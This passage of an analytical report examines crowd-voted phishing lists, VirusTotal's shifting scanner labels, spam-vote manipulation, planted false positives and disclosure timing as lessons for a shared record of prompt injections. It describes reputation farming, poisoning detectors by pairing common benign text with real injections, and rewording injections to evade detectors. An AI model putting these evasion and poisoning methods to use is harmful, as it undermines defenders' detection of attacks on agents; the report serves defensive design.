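A limit on the percentage of mistakes would be fairer to that account but harsher on beginners. Moore and Clayton calculated that ignoring everyone whose submissions were more than 5% invalid would have excluded 1,343 people, or 44% of all submitters, along with 8,433 genuine reports. An attacker could stay under the limit by casting many easy, correct votes.

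The researchers' preferred emergency measure was to count only the moderators' votes whenever PhishTank suspected an attack. Moderators already cast 74% of the votes, so the list could probably have kept running. But the measure would have suspended the public voting it was meant to protect, and moderators also made mistakes, as voters had rejected 1.2% of their submissions.

### Reputation farming

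PhishTank's developers told the researchers that they already gave more weight to users who had been accurate in the past, and that they counted a newcomer's votes only after the newcomer had voted correctly a number of times. This defence would stop an attacker who registered three accounts and voted with them the same day. It does much less against reputation farming, in which an attacker builds up a good track record with little effort and misuses it later.

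Farming a reputation on PhishTank took no skill. Voters confirmed 97% of submissions as phishing, so an attacker who voted "phish" on everything without opening a page would have been right about 97% of the time. Suppose PhishTank had ignored anyone who was wrong on more than 5% of votes. Out of every thousand votes, the attacker could have cast 980 blindly, getting about 29 wrong, and used the other 20 to protect phishing sites. That makes about 49 wrong votes, just under the limit of 50. An honest beginner might have looked less reliable, because users with fewer than 100 votes disagreed with other voters 14% of the time.

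Duplicates made farming even easier. A gang known as "rock-phish" bought domain names and sent spam in which every link was slightly different, although all the links on a domain led to the same place. The gang varied the links to evade spam filters that looked for repeated ones. PhishTank also failed to recognize the duplicates and treated every new link as a new case. The gang's 3,260 domains appeared in 120,662 submissions, 60% of the total, and users cast 550,851 votes on them.

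The gang's links had a recognisable format, so a short program could have voted on them correctly. An attacker who voted only on these duplicates would have made almost no mistakes, which raises the allowance in the example above from 20 malicious votes per thousand to 50. The attacker's correct votes would have added almost nothing useful, since users had already confirmed the same domains dozens of times. Voters also made mistakes despite the repetition. After correctly identifying five phishing links on one of the gang's domains, they voted that a sixth was legitimate.

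*How wise are crowds when assessing phishing websites?* (Moore, 2008) recommends making a crowd's decisions hard to guess, because an attacker can automate any answer that is easy to guess. It also recommends not giving users more work than necessary. A Light Blue Touchpaper blog post on the study, *How effective is the wisdom of crowds as a security mechanism?*, suggests sorting the obvious cases automatically and leaving only the hard ones to voters. That would save effort and make votes harder to fake, since always giving the same answer earns little credit when the cases are mixed.

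### The case for crowds

Web of Trust (WOT) is a browser add-on that shows users' ratings of websites. At its launch in December 2007, it asked people to rate a site's trustworthiness, reliability as a seller, respect for privacy and suitability for children (WOT, 2007). In *Re-evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Web Security*, Chia and Knapskog (2012) found that participation was as lopsided as on PhishTank, but that WOT had taken several measures against manipulation. WOT also identified more bad sites than three automated services did.

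Part of the reason is that WOT's users often reported scams, illegal pharmacies and misuse of personal information, none of which the automated services assessed. Chia and Knapskog also found that a large share of users' input was based on facts that others could check. Their results are a good reason to let the public report problems that automated services don't check for.

They are a weaker answer to Moore and Clayton's worry about attackers, because a list can cover many bad sites and still be easy to rig. On Mozilla's Danish-language review page for Web of Trust, *Anmeldelser af Web of Trust, MyWOT/WOT*, the developer tells a reviewer that an algorithm lets only trustworthy users influence a site's rating. PhishTank's developers had described much the same idea. Whether it works depends on how hard it is to fake a trustworthy-looking account, and the reply gives no figures on that.

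WOT's ratings also draw on phishing lists such as PhishTank's, according to its *Are Reputations based only on user ratings*, so the two services are not independent sources either. Someone who checked a site on both might find two warnings that came from the same PhishTank vote.

### PhishTank after 2008

By 2021 PhishTank's voters were much faster but left many submissions undecided. Saha Roy, Karanjit and Nilizadeh (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Phishing Reports on Twitter*, followed 1,000 new submissions. Voters ruled on 724 of them, in a median time of about 11 minutes. Of the 276 left undecided, the researchers judged 119 to be phishing and 120 to be harmless, and the other 37 had already gone offline. Of the 119 phishing sites, 53 seemed to come from a group that is especially hard for security tools to detect. Volunteers who choose which submissions to vote on may well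 be choosing the easy ones.

Voters rejected 85 of the 724 submissions they ruled on, or 12%, compared with 3% in 2007. Saha Roy and colleagues put the share of false reports at 20.5%, but their figure includes 120 submissions that voters never ruled on. The quality of submissions had fallen a good deal. This made farming slightly harder, because someone who always voted "phish" would now have been right only 88% of the time.

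The researchers also found that PhishTank's indicator of whether a site was still online was wrong for 33% of the addresses. A quarter of the submissions were already offline when they first appeared. Someone who votes on an offline page has to rely on a screenshot, and PhishTank's automatic screenshot may show only that the page is gone.

Talos, the security research group at the technology company Cisco, now runs PhishTank. In June 2026 the site's front page still listed new submissions and invited people to register. Four accounts had sent in 12 of the 15 latest addresses, and two sites appeared twice under slightly different addresses. Fifteen submissions are a tiny sample, but both of the old patterns appear in it. Talos plans to rewrite the system from scratch but has not set a date. It treats a PhishTank verdict as only one factor in deciding whether to block a site for Cisco's customers.

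Correcting a wrong label can be hard for outsiders. In *Does Cisco own PhishTank?*, a thread on Cisco's user forum, RussellDymond describes a college website that attackers broke into in March 2023. RussellDymond, who looked after the site, restored a clean copy the same day, but PhishTank still listed it as phishing about ten months later. PhishTank's instructions tell people to dispute a listing through a link on its page, but RussellDymond could not do so because PhishTank had stopped accepting new accounts. This is one person's account of one site. The original listing may have been correct, in which case the example also shows that a correct label can become wrong within a day.

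### Voting on injections

Much of this applies to a record of prompt injections, which should keep old labels visible when they change so that outsiders can measure its mistakes without rechecking every entry for months. People whose sites it lists need a way to object without an account. The record should also save a copy of each page when the report arrives, since voters may otherwise see different content from what was reported.

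Duplicates would be at least as common in a record of prompt injections, since a few dozen templates made up nearly all the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. If each sighting went to a separate vote, the endless string alone would give an attacker a thousand easy votes with which to build a reputation.

Grouping similar cases, as Khodayari and colleagues did, is the natural remedy, and recent work on phishing shows how little human time it can take. For *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) collected pages from PhishTank and two other sources and grouped similar ones to remove failed downloads and other junk. The human work usually took between one and three hours. But a single mistake then affects the whole group. This risk is greater for injections because tutorials quote them, so the grouping would have to take account of the surrounding text as well as the payload.

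How easy it would be to farm reputation depends on where the reports come from. In the GitHub phrase search by Nakibly and Babo, a voter who always answered "harmless" would have been right 94% of the time, because almost every match was false. That lazy answer is the opposite of PhishTank's, and it would suit a selfish attacker. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed about half of their matches, so a voter who gave the same answer every time in a queue like that would be right only about half the time. Whoever runs the record could create a similar balance by mixing in cases with known answers, or could score voters separately on real injections and on false reports.

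Disagreement about definitions is harder to fix. PhishTank asks a fairly narrow question, and even its moderators disagreed about the answer. Some counted sites that recruit people to launder stolen money as phishing, because phishing gangs need such people, although the sites do not steal passwords themselves. Injections raise this problem far more often. One voter will see a publisher's hidden request for random numbers as a defence and another will see it as an attack, though both have read the text correctly.

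The mathematical case for voting assumes that each voter has some chance of being right, which does not hold without an agreed definition of an attack. More votes then only show more precisely which view is more popular among the people who voted. Weighting votes by how often each voter has agreed with the majority could make the labels worse. If most early voters consider publishers' traps harmless, a careful voter who always labels them as attacks will look unreliable, and their votes will then count for less on an ordinary password theft too.

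Voters could more usefully answer narrower questions, such as whether the text is addressed to an AI system, whether the page hides it from human readers, and what instructions it contains for the AI. Two people who disagree about whether the publisher's line is an attack could still agree on all three answers.

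## VirusTotal, spam buttons and reports planted by attackers

VirusTotal, a website that Google owns, uses software instead of the human votes that PhishTank relies on. Anyone can upload a suspicious file or submit a web address, and scanners from more than 70 security companies check it.

### One file, seventy verdicts

Some of the companies give VirusTotal a copy of their scanner, and others let it send files to a scanner on their own servers. VirusTotal lists each scanner's verdict and shows how many flagged the file, such as "34/72", but gives no overall verdict. *MH-1M* (2025), a paper on a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, notes that researchers often use this count as a measure of confidence. One or two detections may be a false alarm, while eight or more make it far more likely the file is malicious.

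VirusTotal also passes files on to security companies whose scanners missed them, and some paying customers can download files from the collection. Someone who uploads a confidential document may therefore be giving it to strangers. Release notes from VirusTotal (2023) describe a private option that deletes the file and the report after 24 hours by default but doesn't include the scan by seventy antivirus products.

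This sharing makes VirusTotal very useful to defenders. It also means that a single misleading upload can reach dozens of companies.

### How often verdicts change

*Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained how they turned the scanners' verdicts into a label, 82 counted a file as malicious if the number of scanners flagging it reached a threshold. In 50 of those 82, the threshold was one scanner. Of all 115 papers, 104 looked at the verdicts only once.

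To see how much the date of a single check matters, the researchers chose 14,423 Windows programs that VirusTotal first received on 31 August 2018. About half had been flagged by at least one scanner. They had VirusTotal rescan every file daily for 396 days, losing 18 days to technical problems, and tracked the 65 scanners present throughout.

The study recorded 2,571,809 flips, meaning changes in one scanner's verdict on one file. That is one flip for every 133 daily verdicts, but with 65 scanners it means an average of one flip per file every two days. The flips were spread very unevenly, and nearly half of the files had fewer than ten in the whole period.

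About 68% of the flips were part of brief glitches, in which a scanner changed its verdict and changed it back the next day. Scanning a file on three consecutive days catches most of these glitches. Two-thirds of all flips followed a scanner update. In another 15%, the same version of a scanner gave a different verdict the next day, and the researchers had no good explanation.

Waiting for the verdicts to settle didn't help much. Only 9% of the files had no further flips from any scanner after day 50.

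### What a threshold does to the label

With *t* = 1, the most popular rule in the literature and one of the least stable, 41.6% of the files counted as malicious on some days and harmless on others. The share fell to 3.1% with *t* = 2, stayed below 10% for every threshold up to 31, and rose to 30.2% at 40. With a threshold of 2, a single erratic scanner can't make a file count as malicious on its own. At 40, even a widely detected file can have a count close enough to the threshold that its label keeps changing. The exact percentages depend on the sample, which the researchers deliberately split between flagged and unflagged files.

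An invented example shows how the threshold and the date interact. A photographer writes a small program that renames pictures, and scrambles its code so nobody can copy it. The program is harmless and never changes.

| Date of scan | Scanners that flag it | Label if *t* = 1 | Label if *t* = 5 | Label if *t* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 1 | malicious | harmless | harmless |
| 2 March | 0 | harmless | harmless | harmless |
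| 20 March | 7 | malicious | malicious | harmless |
| 1 June | 1 | malicious | harmless | harmless |

On 1 March, one scanner flags the program because of its scrambled code, but the next day it no longer does. By 20 March it flags the program again, and so does a second company's scanner, because of an update. Five other products license that company's technology, so the count rises to seven. By June the company has corrected its mistake. A threshold of 10 gives the right label every time, but it would also label a new virus harmless if only six scanners had recognised it so far.

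A stable label can also be wrong. To test whether labels were accurate, Zhu and colleagues scrambled the code of known ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. They made 120 new samples this way and checked that they still worked. They also made 80 files by scrambling two harmless programs in the same way, and built 156 ordinary programs without scrambling.

When the harmless files were ordinary programs, any threshold between about 2 and 15 worked well. When they were scrambled, only thresholds between 45 and 55 kept at least 95% of the alarms correct while still catching half of the ransomware. About three-quarters of the scanners flagged at least one of the scrambled harmless files, possibly because they treated scrambling itself as a sign of malware. Legitimate companies also scramble code, to protect it from copying. The test was small and used only ransomware, but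 it shows that many scanners can make the same mistake, a problem that also limits human voting. Hidden text could cause the same problem for injection detectors. Those that treat it as proof of an attack would wrongly flag the standard form text that GitHub hides in thousands of ordinary posts.

In 2023, Wang, Wang and colleagues published a much larger study, *Re-measuring the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines from Millions of Samples*. It used all of VirusTotal's scan data from 14 months, which came to 847 million reports on 571 million files. It covered many file types, whereas the earlier study's main sample contained only Windows programs. Some of its findings contradict earlier research.

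The larger dataset can't simply replace the smaller one, though. It has 847 million reports for 571 million files, so at least 295 million files (52%) had only one report, and detecting a flip takes at least two. The daily rescans are therefore still the better guide to how individual scanners behave, although the 2023 data better reflects what VirusTotal's users normally see.

Scanners' verdicts can change enough in a few weeks to alter a study's results. For *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection*, Salem (2020) labelled two sets of 100 apps by hand and rescanned them every two weeks from July to November 2019. One published rule calls an app malicious if at least two of ten chosen scanners flag it. On a scale where 1 means perfect labels and 0 means labels no better than chance, the rule's score on the newer apps fell from just above 0.3 to almost 0 in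 two weeks, then rose to about 0.45 two weeks later. On the older apps, most rules' scores were fairly steady. A hundred apps is a small sample, but a researcher who scanned them only in mid-September could not have noticed the problem.

Salem also wanted the apps' earlier scan reports, but VirusTotal did not offer them under an academic licence. A record of prompt injections could avoid this problem by keeping every verdict with its date and the detector's version.

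Complete reversals seem to be rare once a file has an established label. *LAMDA* (2025), a dataset that tracks label changes, contains 7,892 malicious Android apps from 2023, and only 15 of them (0.19%) now count as harmless. New files are harder to label, and most reports to a live record would be new.

### Scanners that move together

A count of ten detections is weaker evidence if the ten companies did not examine the file separately. Zhu and colleagues compared the scanners' daily verdicts and found five groups, with 16 scanners in total, whose members gave very similar verdicts. The largest group had six members, including BitDefender, G Data, Emsisoft and ESET. On average, two scanners from this group gave almost identical sequences of verdicts on 98% of the files. Some of that agreement is unsurprising, since nearly all the scanners judged many of the files harmless, but the other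 49 scanners did not agree this closely on the same files.

This is partly because some antivirus companies license others' technology. According to Rashed and Suarez-Tangil, in *An Analysis of Android Malware Classification Services*, Emsisoft, G Data and Tencent use BitDefender's technology, F-Secure uses Avira's, and Qihoo 360 uses both. One mistake at BitDefender could therefore produce several detections, perhaps enough to meet a rule such as *t* = 4, without a second company having looked at the file.

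The researchers also looked for scanners that tended to change a verdict within a week after another scanner had made the same change. F-Secure, AegisLab, Comodo and Arcabit often followed others. This doesn't prove copying, because the scanners could all have been reacting to the same outside blacklist at different speeds.

A common remedy is to use only reputable scanners, but F-Secure was on the list of nine such scanners that the researchers compiled from earlier papers. Symantec, also on that list, flagged many of the harmless scrambled programs. Zhu and colleagues suggest giving less weight to scanners that nearly always agree. That is sensible, but someone would have to keep checking which scanners agree, since the groups were slightly different for Android apps.

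Other scanners disagree a great deal. In a set of 2.47 million malicious Android apps, Rashed and Suarez-Tangil found that no single scanner flagged more than 64%, and no two scanners both flagged more than 52%. If a record publishes only a count, readers can't see the copying or the disagreement. Injection detectors could easily develop the same problem, because two companies may build on the same open model or train on the same public test set, and their detectors would then make many of the same mistakes.

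### Scanning text written for agents

VirusTotal now also checks material meant for AI agents. ClawHub is a public registry of skills, which are mostly written instructions that tell the OpenClaw agent how to do a task. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three checks that ClawHub runs on each skill: a program that searches for suspicious patterns, a scanner based on a language model, and VirusTotal.

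All three checks gave a clear result for 61,990 skills. At least one check flagged 24,148 of them, so 39% would be suspicious under a rule of *t* = 1. All three flagged 446, so 0.7% would be suspicious under *t* = 3.

Two people with software security experience then judged whether 180 skills deserved a human review, which is a much lower bar than being malicious. They did not see the results beforehand. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that VirusTotal had flagged 25% of the skills that deserved a review, and that about half of its flags were correct. The language-model scanner flagged 61% of the skills that deserved a review, and 67% of its flags were correct. The reviewers would also have flagged 24% of the skills that no check had flagged. These estimates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could recover.

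The checks also look for different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) describes VirusTotal as providing traditional evidence about malware and reputation, while SkillSpector, a scanner that uses a language model, looks for risky behaviour in the instructions, and its findings are only advisory. A skill can be free of viruses and still tell an agent to do something risky. VirusTotal also has trouble with web pages, where many injections appear. In *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2019) built their own phishing sites and found that even the best companies' scanners missed 30% of them. A record of injections would need detectors built to find injections, and should treat a clean result from VirusTotal as very weak evidence that none is present.

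### Kaspersky's harmless files

In 2010 the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky tested whether competitors copied its verdicts. *Kaspersky virus total and unacceptable shortcuts* (WeLiveSecurity, 2010), a post by its rival ESET, describes the experiment.

1. Kaspersky created 20 harmless programs.
2. It set its own scanner to flag ten of them as malicious.
3. It uploaded the files to VirusTotal, where other companies could see its verdicts.
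4. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies were flagging the files that Kaspersky had falsely flagged.

ESET, which was not among the 14, thought the result was less dramatic than it sounded. Several companies had flagged only one or two of the files, and at least one had called them suspicious rather than malicious. Some scanners may have reacted to a feature of the programs instead of copying Kaspersky. ESET also pointed out that the fake detections may have caused scanners to flag innocent software that Kaspersky had never uploaded. At least two products later flagged a trivial program that someone had built with the same tools and settings as Kaspersky's files.

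Accounts differ on who created the files and how many there were. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) says a German computer magazine created ten. The Reuters story it was summarising, as printed by Lincoln Daily News, says Kaspersky created the ten files. Kaspersky's statement in *Kaspersky accused of creating fake malware to trip up competitors* puts the number of uploads at 20 and calls them a one-time experiment. The two numbers are compatible because only ten of the 20 files had a false detection.

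Panda Security had a similar experience with a harmless file that it had published for testing its customers' connections and had set its own servers to flag. In *Automated false positives*, the company argues that copied verdicts are an industry-wide problem from which no one is immune, including Kaspersky. Boris Sharov, the head of the Russian antivirus company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity about a test in which seven products at first flagged slightly modified clean files. A week later, half of all products flagged them, although Dr.Web had never flagged them and had told the testing laboratory that they were clean. If Sharov's account is accurate, a false label can spread without anyone vouching for it.

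ESET and Kaspersky soon published a joint statement on Securelist, *Cascading false positives*, in which they agreed that copied errors were a serious problem but said that VirusTotal was not to blame. VirusTotal's operators had never recommended using its results instead of examining a file. ESET's earlier post had recommended checking samples before adding a detection, but with tens of thousands of new files a day, companies had a strong reason to skip that step.

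### The accusations of 2015

Five years later, two former Kaspersky employees alleged to Reuters that the company had gone much further, secretly tricking competitors into flagging legitimate files. According to Security Affairs' *Kaspersky accused of sabotage to harm competitors*, the alleged sabotage lasted more than ten years and peaked between 2009 and 2013. The main targets were reportedly Microsoft, AVG and Avast.

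Schneier on Security's *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?* describes an alleged technique in which engineers took an important file found on many computers, added malicious code to it and sent the altered file anonymously to VirusTotal. Competitors' scanners would rightly flag the altered file. If the two files were similar enough, the scanners might also flag the original and remove it from customers' machines.

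Eugene Kaspersky, the company's founder, called the story "complete BS" and said his company had itself been a victim of such attacks. Sharov also doubted that Kaspersky would deliberately attack its competitors. ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations* reports that an unknown actor sent slightly altered legitimate files to VirusTotal in 2012 and 2013, and that Kaspersky's product was among those that then flagged legitimate files. The damage to Kaspersky's own product makes the attack look less like a simple plan to hurt competitors, though it doesn't clear the company.

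The 2010 experiment is publicly known, and it supports the claim that a false verdict could influence other companies. The later wave of altered files also seems to have happened, but the allegation that Kaspersky was behind it is based on accounts from anonymous former employees.

The technique would transfer quite easily to a record of injections. An attacker could take a sentence that appears on thousands of innocent pages, such as a standard cookie notice, and submit many pages that combine it with a real injection. Reviewers would confirm every report because every report would be accurate, but a detector trained on those entries might learn to treat the cookie notice as a warning sign. Saving ordinary pages with the same notice alongside the attacks would make this harder, because the notice would then appear in both groups.

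### Ransomware that would not run

The American non-profit MITRE runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which includes a less famous case called *VirusTotal Poisoning*. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware. Somebody had submitted many samples to a file-sharing platform in a short time.

The samples' code was between 74% and 98% similar, and all had the same creation time. The researchers concluded that someone had used a tool called metame, which rewrites a program's code, to turn one original into many variants. Some of the variants would not run, but security companies' scanners still assigned them to the ransomware family.

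The flood of variants and the resulting labels are well documented. ATLAS also says that the samples poisoned the data used to train machine-learning models, but the case study doesn't measure how much worse any model became. It also doesn't identify who was responsible or establish a motive, and someone trying out the tool could have left much the same traces as a saboteur.

The rise in reports made one piece of ransomware look like a growing threat, which was misleading even if no model was affected. A thousand machine-generated rewordings of one injection would have the same effect unless the record grouped reports by submitter as well as by template.

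A more recent study deliberately tracked harmless files through the industry. For *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent 30 security companies and services a set of safe programs built to imitate software that records keystrokes. Whenever someone ran a program, it contacted a web address containing a code for that run, so the researchers could see where the program had been and who had passed it on.

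Once companies shared what they had found, someone almost always blocked the addresses or took them down. This was a reasonable response, since the programs were built to look suspicious, but it shows that a convincing fake can trigger real blocking. The researchers also found more than 800 files uploaded to VirusTotal within 90 days in early 2025 that contained addresses belonging to security companies' analysis systems. Attackers use lists of these addresses to make malware appear harmless while a company examines it.

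### Voting for spam

Webmail services let users correct the spam filter by marking messages in the spam folder as "not spam". If many users do this for one sender, the filter becomes more likely to let that sender's messages through, so spammers can also click the button to help their own messages reach inboxes.

Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or Ham?*, studied four months of votes from a large webmail provider. Spammers were using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on spam, which let the computers sending it continue for longer. They were doing the same thing as PhishTank's selfish attacker, on a much larger scale. The researchers identified 1.1 million accounts that had probably taken part, nearly ten times as many as existing methods found.

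The researchers grouped accounts that had voted for mail from the same senders. Checking accounts one at a time was not enough, because an account used only for voting may never send any spam and needs to cast only a few votes. Accounts that work for one spammer often vote for mail from the same long list of obscure computers, which honest strangers rarely do because they rescue only the occasional newsletter or shop receipt. Moore and Clayton had looked for the same kind of overlap among PhishTank's voters.

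The researchers report a false positive rate of 0.17%. If they use the term in its usual sense, the method would wrongly flag 1,700 of every million honest voters. That would be a lot of people to lock out of their email, but silently ignoring their "not spam" votes would do them little harm. The maintainers of a record could likewise set aside suspicious reporters' votes for review without banning the reporters.

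In *Attacks against machine learning*, a 2018 overview, Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, says that advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This figure counts campaigns, not the false reports they contained or the spam that got through.

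Bursztein recommends several defences:

- Limit how much of the training data can come from any small group of users or internet addresses.
- Compare each new version of the filter with the old one before releasing it, and investigate large changes.
- Keep a fixed set of cases that every new version must get right.

The first defence works better for Gmail than it would for a new record. Gmail has so many users that it can ignore most of what any small group reports and still have plenty of data. In a record with a few dozen active contributors, the same limit would discard many of the honest reports, as it would have on PhishTank. The fixed set of cases doesn't depend on having many contributors. If a new batch of reports made a detector start flagging a well-known bank's ordinary home page, the operators would have good reason to examine that batch before publishing it.

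### Should users have to contribute?

By 2016, some security companies were using other companies' scan results from VirusTotal without adding a scanner of their own. In May that year, VirusTotal announced in *Maintaining a healthy community* that scanning companies would have to add their scanners to the public site to keep receiving antivirus results through its data service. New scanners would also need certification or independent reviews that followed the antivirus industry's testing standards.

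One argument for this rule is partly about fairness. If every company could copy the results for free, fewer would pay people to examine files, and eventually there would be few results worth copying. Sharov complained to KrebsOnSecurity that some products succeeded by "just following others". A public scanner is also easier to judge, because anyone can compare its verdicts with those of other scanners.

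Some copying is efficient, though. A commenter on the same article, kurt wismer, argued that companies which trust one another can divide up the work, and that rechecking every verdict would defeat the purpose. This is a serious argument when there are more than a million submissions a day, but it holds only if everyone knows which verdicts are copies. When companies divide the work, each file gets one careful opinion, and a reader who sees it repeated 14 times can mistake it for 14 separate opinions.

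The rule can also help attackers, because malware writers can test their work against any scanner added to VirusTotal. They can upload a draft, see which scanners catch it and keep changing it until none do. An injection detector would face the same risk, and rewording a sentence is usually easier than rewriting a program.

The scanner a company contributes may also differ from the product its customers use. Zhu and colleagues compared the VirusTotal and desktop versions of 36 companies' scanners and found that, on average, the two versions disagreed on 25% of the samples in one ransomware set and 29% in the other. A company could also meet the requirement with a scanner that relies largely on someone else's technology, which would give the site very little new information.

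Galloway and colleagues found that 67% of the companies and services they tested ran the submitted programs, but only 17% shared what they learned. Four central companies did much of the redistribution. This suggests that many companies will use shared information without adding to it unless someone requires them to. The study measured the sharing of technical clues rather than scanner verdicts, so it does not show that VirusTotal's rule failed.

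Companies that run popular agents would be the most valuable contributors to a record of injections, since they can see attacks that no web crawler reaches. It would be reasonable to require them to contribute in return for fuller access. This requirement should apply only to organisations that have something to share, because it would otherwise shut out a student with no agent to monitor, or a small site owner who wants to know why agents refuse to open a page.

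The record's operators should ask these companies for observations rather than verdicts. A company can easily copy a verdict without anyone being able to tell. An observation comes with a saved page, a time and a place, so a copy will usually match an existing observation, and inventing one takes more work. The operators shouldn't set a fixed quota, because companies could meet it most easily by submitting the endless string repeatedly.

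## Software vulnerability disclosure and the timing of publication

The operators of a record must decide when to publish an observation they trust. People who find security flaws in software have faced the same decision for decades. Most now follow coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes the details.

### From private report to publication

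CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, helps finders and software makers deal with each other. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes roughly these steps:

1. A finder reports a flaw, and CERT/CC contacts the vendor, meaning the company or project that makes the software.
2. The vendor writes and tests a fix, with CERT/CC's help if necessary.
3. They tell downstream vendors, who build the software into their own products, and if possible give them the fix privately.
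4. The flaw receives a CVE ID, a public reference number.
5. The vendor releases the fix, and CERT/CC publishes a description of the flaw.

If the vendor never replies, CERT/CC tries to warn the downstream vendors, sends the vendor a reminder and publishes anyway.

The period of secrecy is called an embargo. It has to cover the fix as well as the flaw, because an attacker who compares the new version of a program with the old one can often work out what was wrong.

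An embargo without a deadline would let a vendor ignore a vulnerability report for years. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. It may choose another date if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or if the remedy requires changing an established standard.

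Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If the vendor releases a fix in that time, the team waits 30 days after the fix before publishing, so that users can install it (Google Project Zero, 2019). For a flaw reported on 1 March, the deadline is 30 May. If the vendor releases a fix on 20 April, the team publishes on 20 May, and if the fix comes on 29 May, the team publishes on 28 June. If there is no fix, it publishes on 30 May.

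Some finders shorten the deadline once attackers are exploiting a flaw. The security company VulnCheck cuts it from 120 days to 7 in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, reasoning that attackers already know about the flaw and defenders don't. It also counts any published fix as disclosure.

In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing that a report exists long before it publishes the details. Willis (2025) explains that a fix often takes a long time to reach the products that depend on it. For example, a chip maker may fix its driver months before a phone company includes the fix in its phones. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero now publishes the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, so that the phone company knows to ask about a fix.

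The notice also tells attackers where to look. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) expressed mixed feelings about the change in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*. The notice helps attackers less when the product is large. One entry in *Reporting Transparency*, Google Project Zero's public list of these reports, gives the product as "macOS Frameworks", which covers an enormous amount of code. The name of a small program would be a much better hint. Project Zero was still updating the list in November 2026, but that doesn't show whether fixes now reach users sooner.

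### A catalogue of flaws under attack

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. A flaw needs a CVE ID, reliable evidence that attackers are exploiting it, and a clear remedy, such as an update, to be listed. Each entry names the product, briefly describes the flaw and gives US federal agencies a date by which they must act. It does not include the exploit (the code or input that makes the attack work).

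CISA can count a vulnerability as "exploited" even if the attack failed or targeted a decoy computer. Scanning for vulnerable machines does not count, nor does a researcher's published demonstration. Under a similar rule for prompt injections, a text that reached an agent and failed would count, but one that somebody had only found on a page would not.

The catalogue can leave out the exploit because its readers don't need it. An administrator who learns that attackers are exploiting PHP can install the new version without knowing how the attack works. When scam pages ask AI advert checkers for approval, an agent's developer has no such update to install and would need the text of the injection to build a defence. A catalogue of injections without that text could therefore help people decide which attacks to worry about, but would help them less in defending against those attacks.

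### What publication does to attacks

The best-known evidence comes from Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, who studied zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before its public disclosure. Dumitraş lists their original 2012 paper as *Before We Knew It*, and *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2013) describes the method for a wider audience.

The researchers began with known flaws and their disclosure dates, then used the security company Symantec's public descriptions of malware to find threats that exploited each flaw. They took digital fingerprints of the malicious files from Symantec's antivirus data and searched for them in old records of files downloaded on 11 million computers. If a file had appeared before the disclosure date, somebody had probably been using the flaw while it was still secret.

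"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of zero-day attacks, identified 18 flaws that were exploited before they were publicly disclosed, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. eWeek reported that the attacks began between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

Publication may not have caused all of the increase. A growing attack is more likely to be noticed, and somebody who notices it may disclose the flaw, so some of the growth may have led to disclosure. The method also undercounts early attacks because it can only trace files that antivirus software eventually recognised. A version that attackers used twice and then abandoned would probably be missing. Disclosure, a fix and working exploit code often arrive within days of one another, and the study has no comparison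 group of similar flaws that stayed secret.

Still, better detection is unlikely to explain a hundred-thousand-fold rise. Publication very probably attracts attackers to at least some flaws. That doesn't mean publication does more harm than good, because the study counts attacks and not the damage they do. Two attacks on computers without the fix may do more damage than two thousand on computers that have it.

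Attackers already had all 18 flaws, so the findings are more relevant to an injection found on a live page than to a new trick that researchers devise in a laboratory.

In July 2026, the security company Searchlight Cyber warned of a flaw in WordPress, software for running websites, as soon as a fix was available. Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* reports that other people posted tools demonstrating the attack within hours and that scanning began immediately. The full technical account was published only after those tools were circulating, so withholding it gained defenders a few hours at most.

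Earlier that year, attackers targeted a flaw in cPanel, a control panel for web hosting, even though the vendor had not yet disclosed it. MacDonald's *Field Notes* describes 17 days of quiet probing before the disclosure.

### Microsoft's early warnings

A vendor can also tell selected defenders before the public. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program, Microsoft gives security companies details of flaws shortly before it releases the fixes, so their products can block attacks from the day of release.

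In May 2025 a researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking contest. Microsoft released fixes on 8 July, but it said attackers had started trying to exploit the flaws on 7 July. The fixes were incomplete, and attackers soon found ways round them. Microsoft had shared details of the flaws with members of its early-notification programme in the two weeks before it released the fixes, and Bloomberg reported that the company was investigating whether one of them had leaked the information.

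In August, Microsoft stopped giving demonstration code to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China. Those companies would instead receive a general written description at the same time as the fixes.

The timing is consistent with a leak but doesn't prove one. Attackers could have found the flaws themselves, especially since the contest had shown that SharePoint was worth examining. Microsoft acted on a suspicion when it cut the access, and had not publicly blamed any company. Anyone running such a scheme may never have more than a suspicion, because a leaked description looks the same whoever passed it on.

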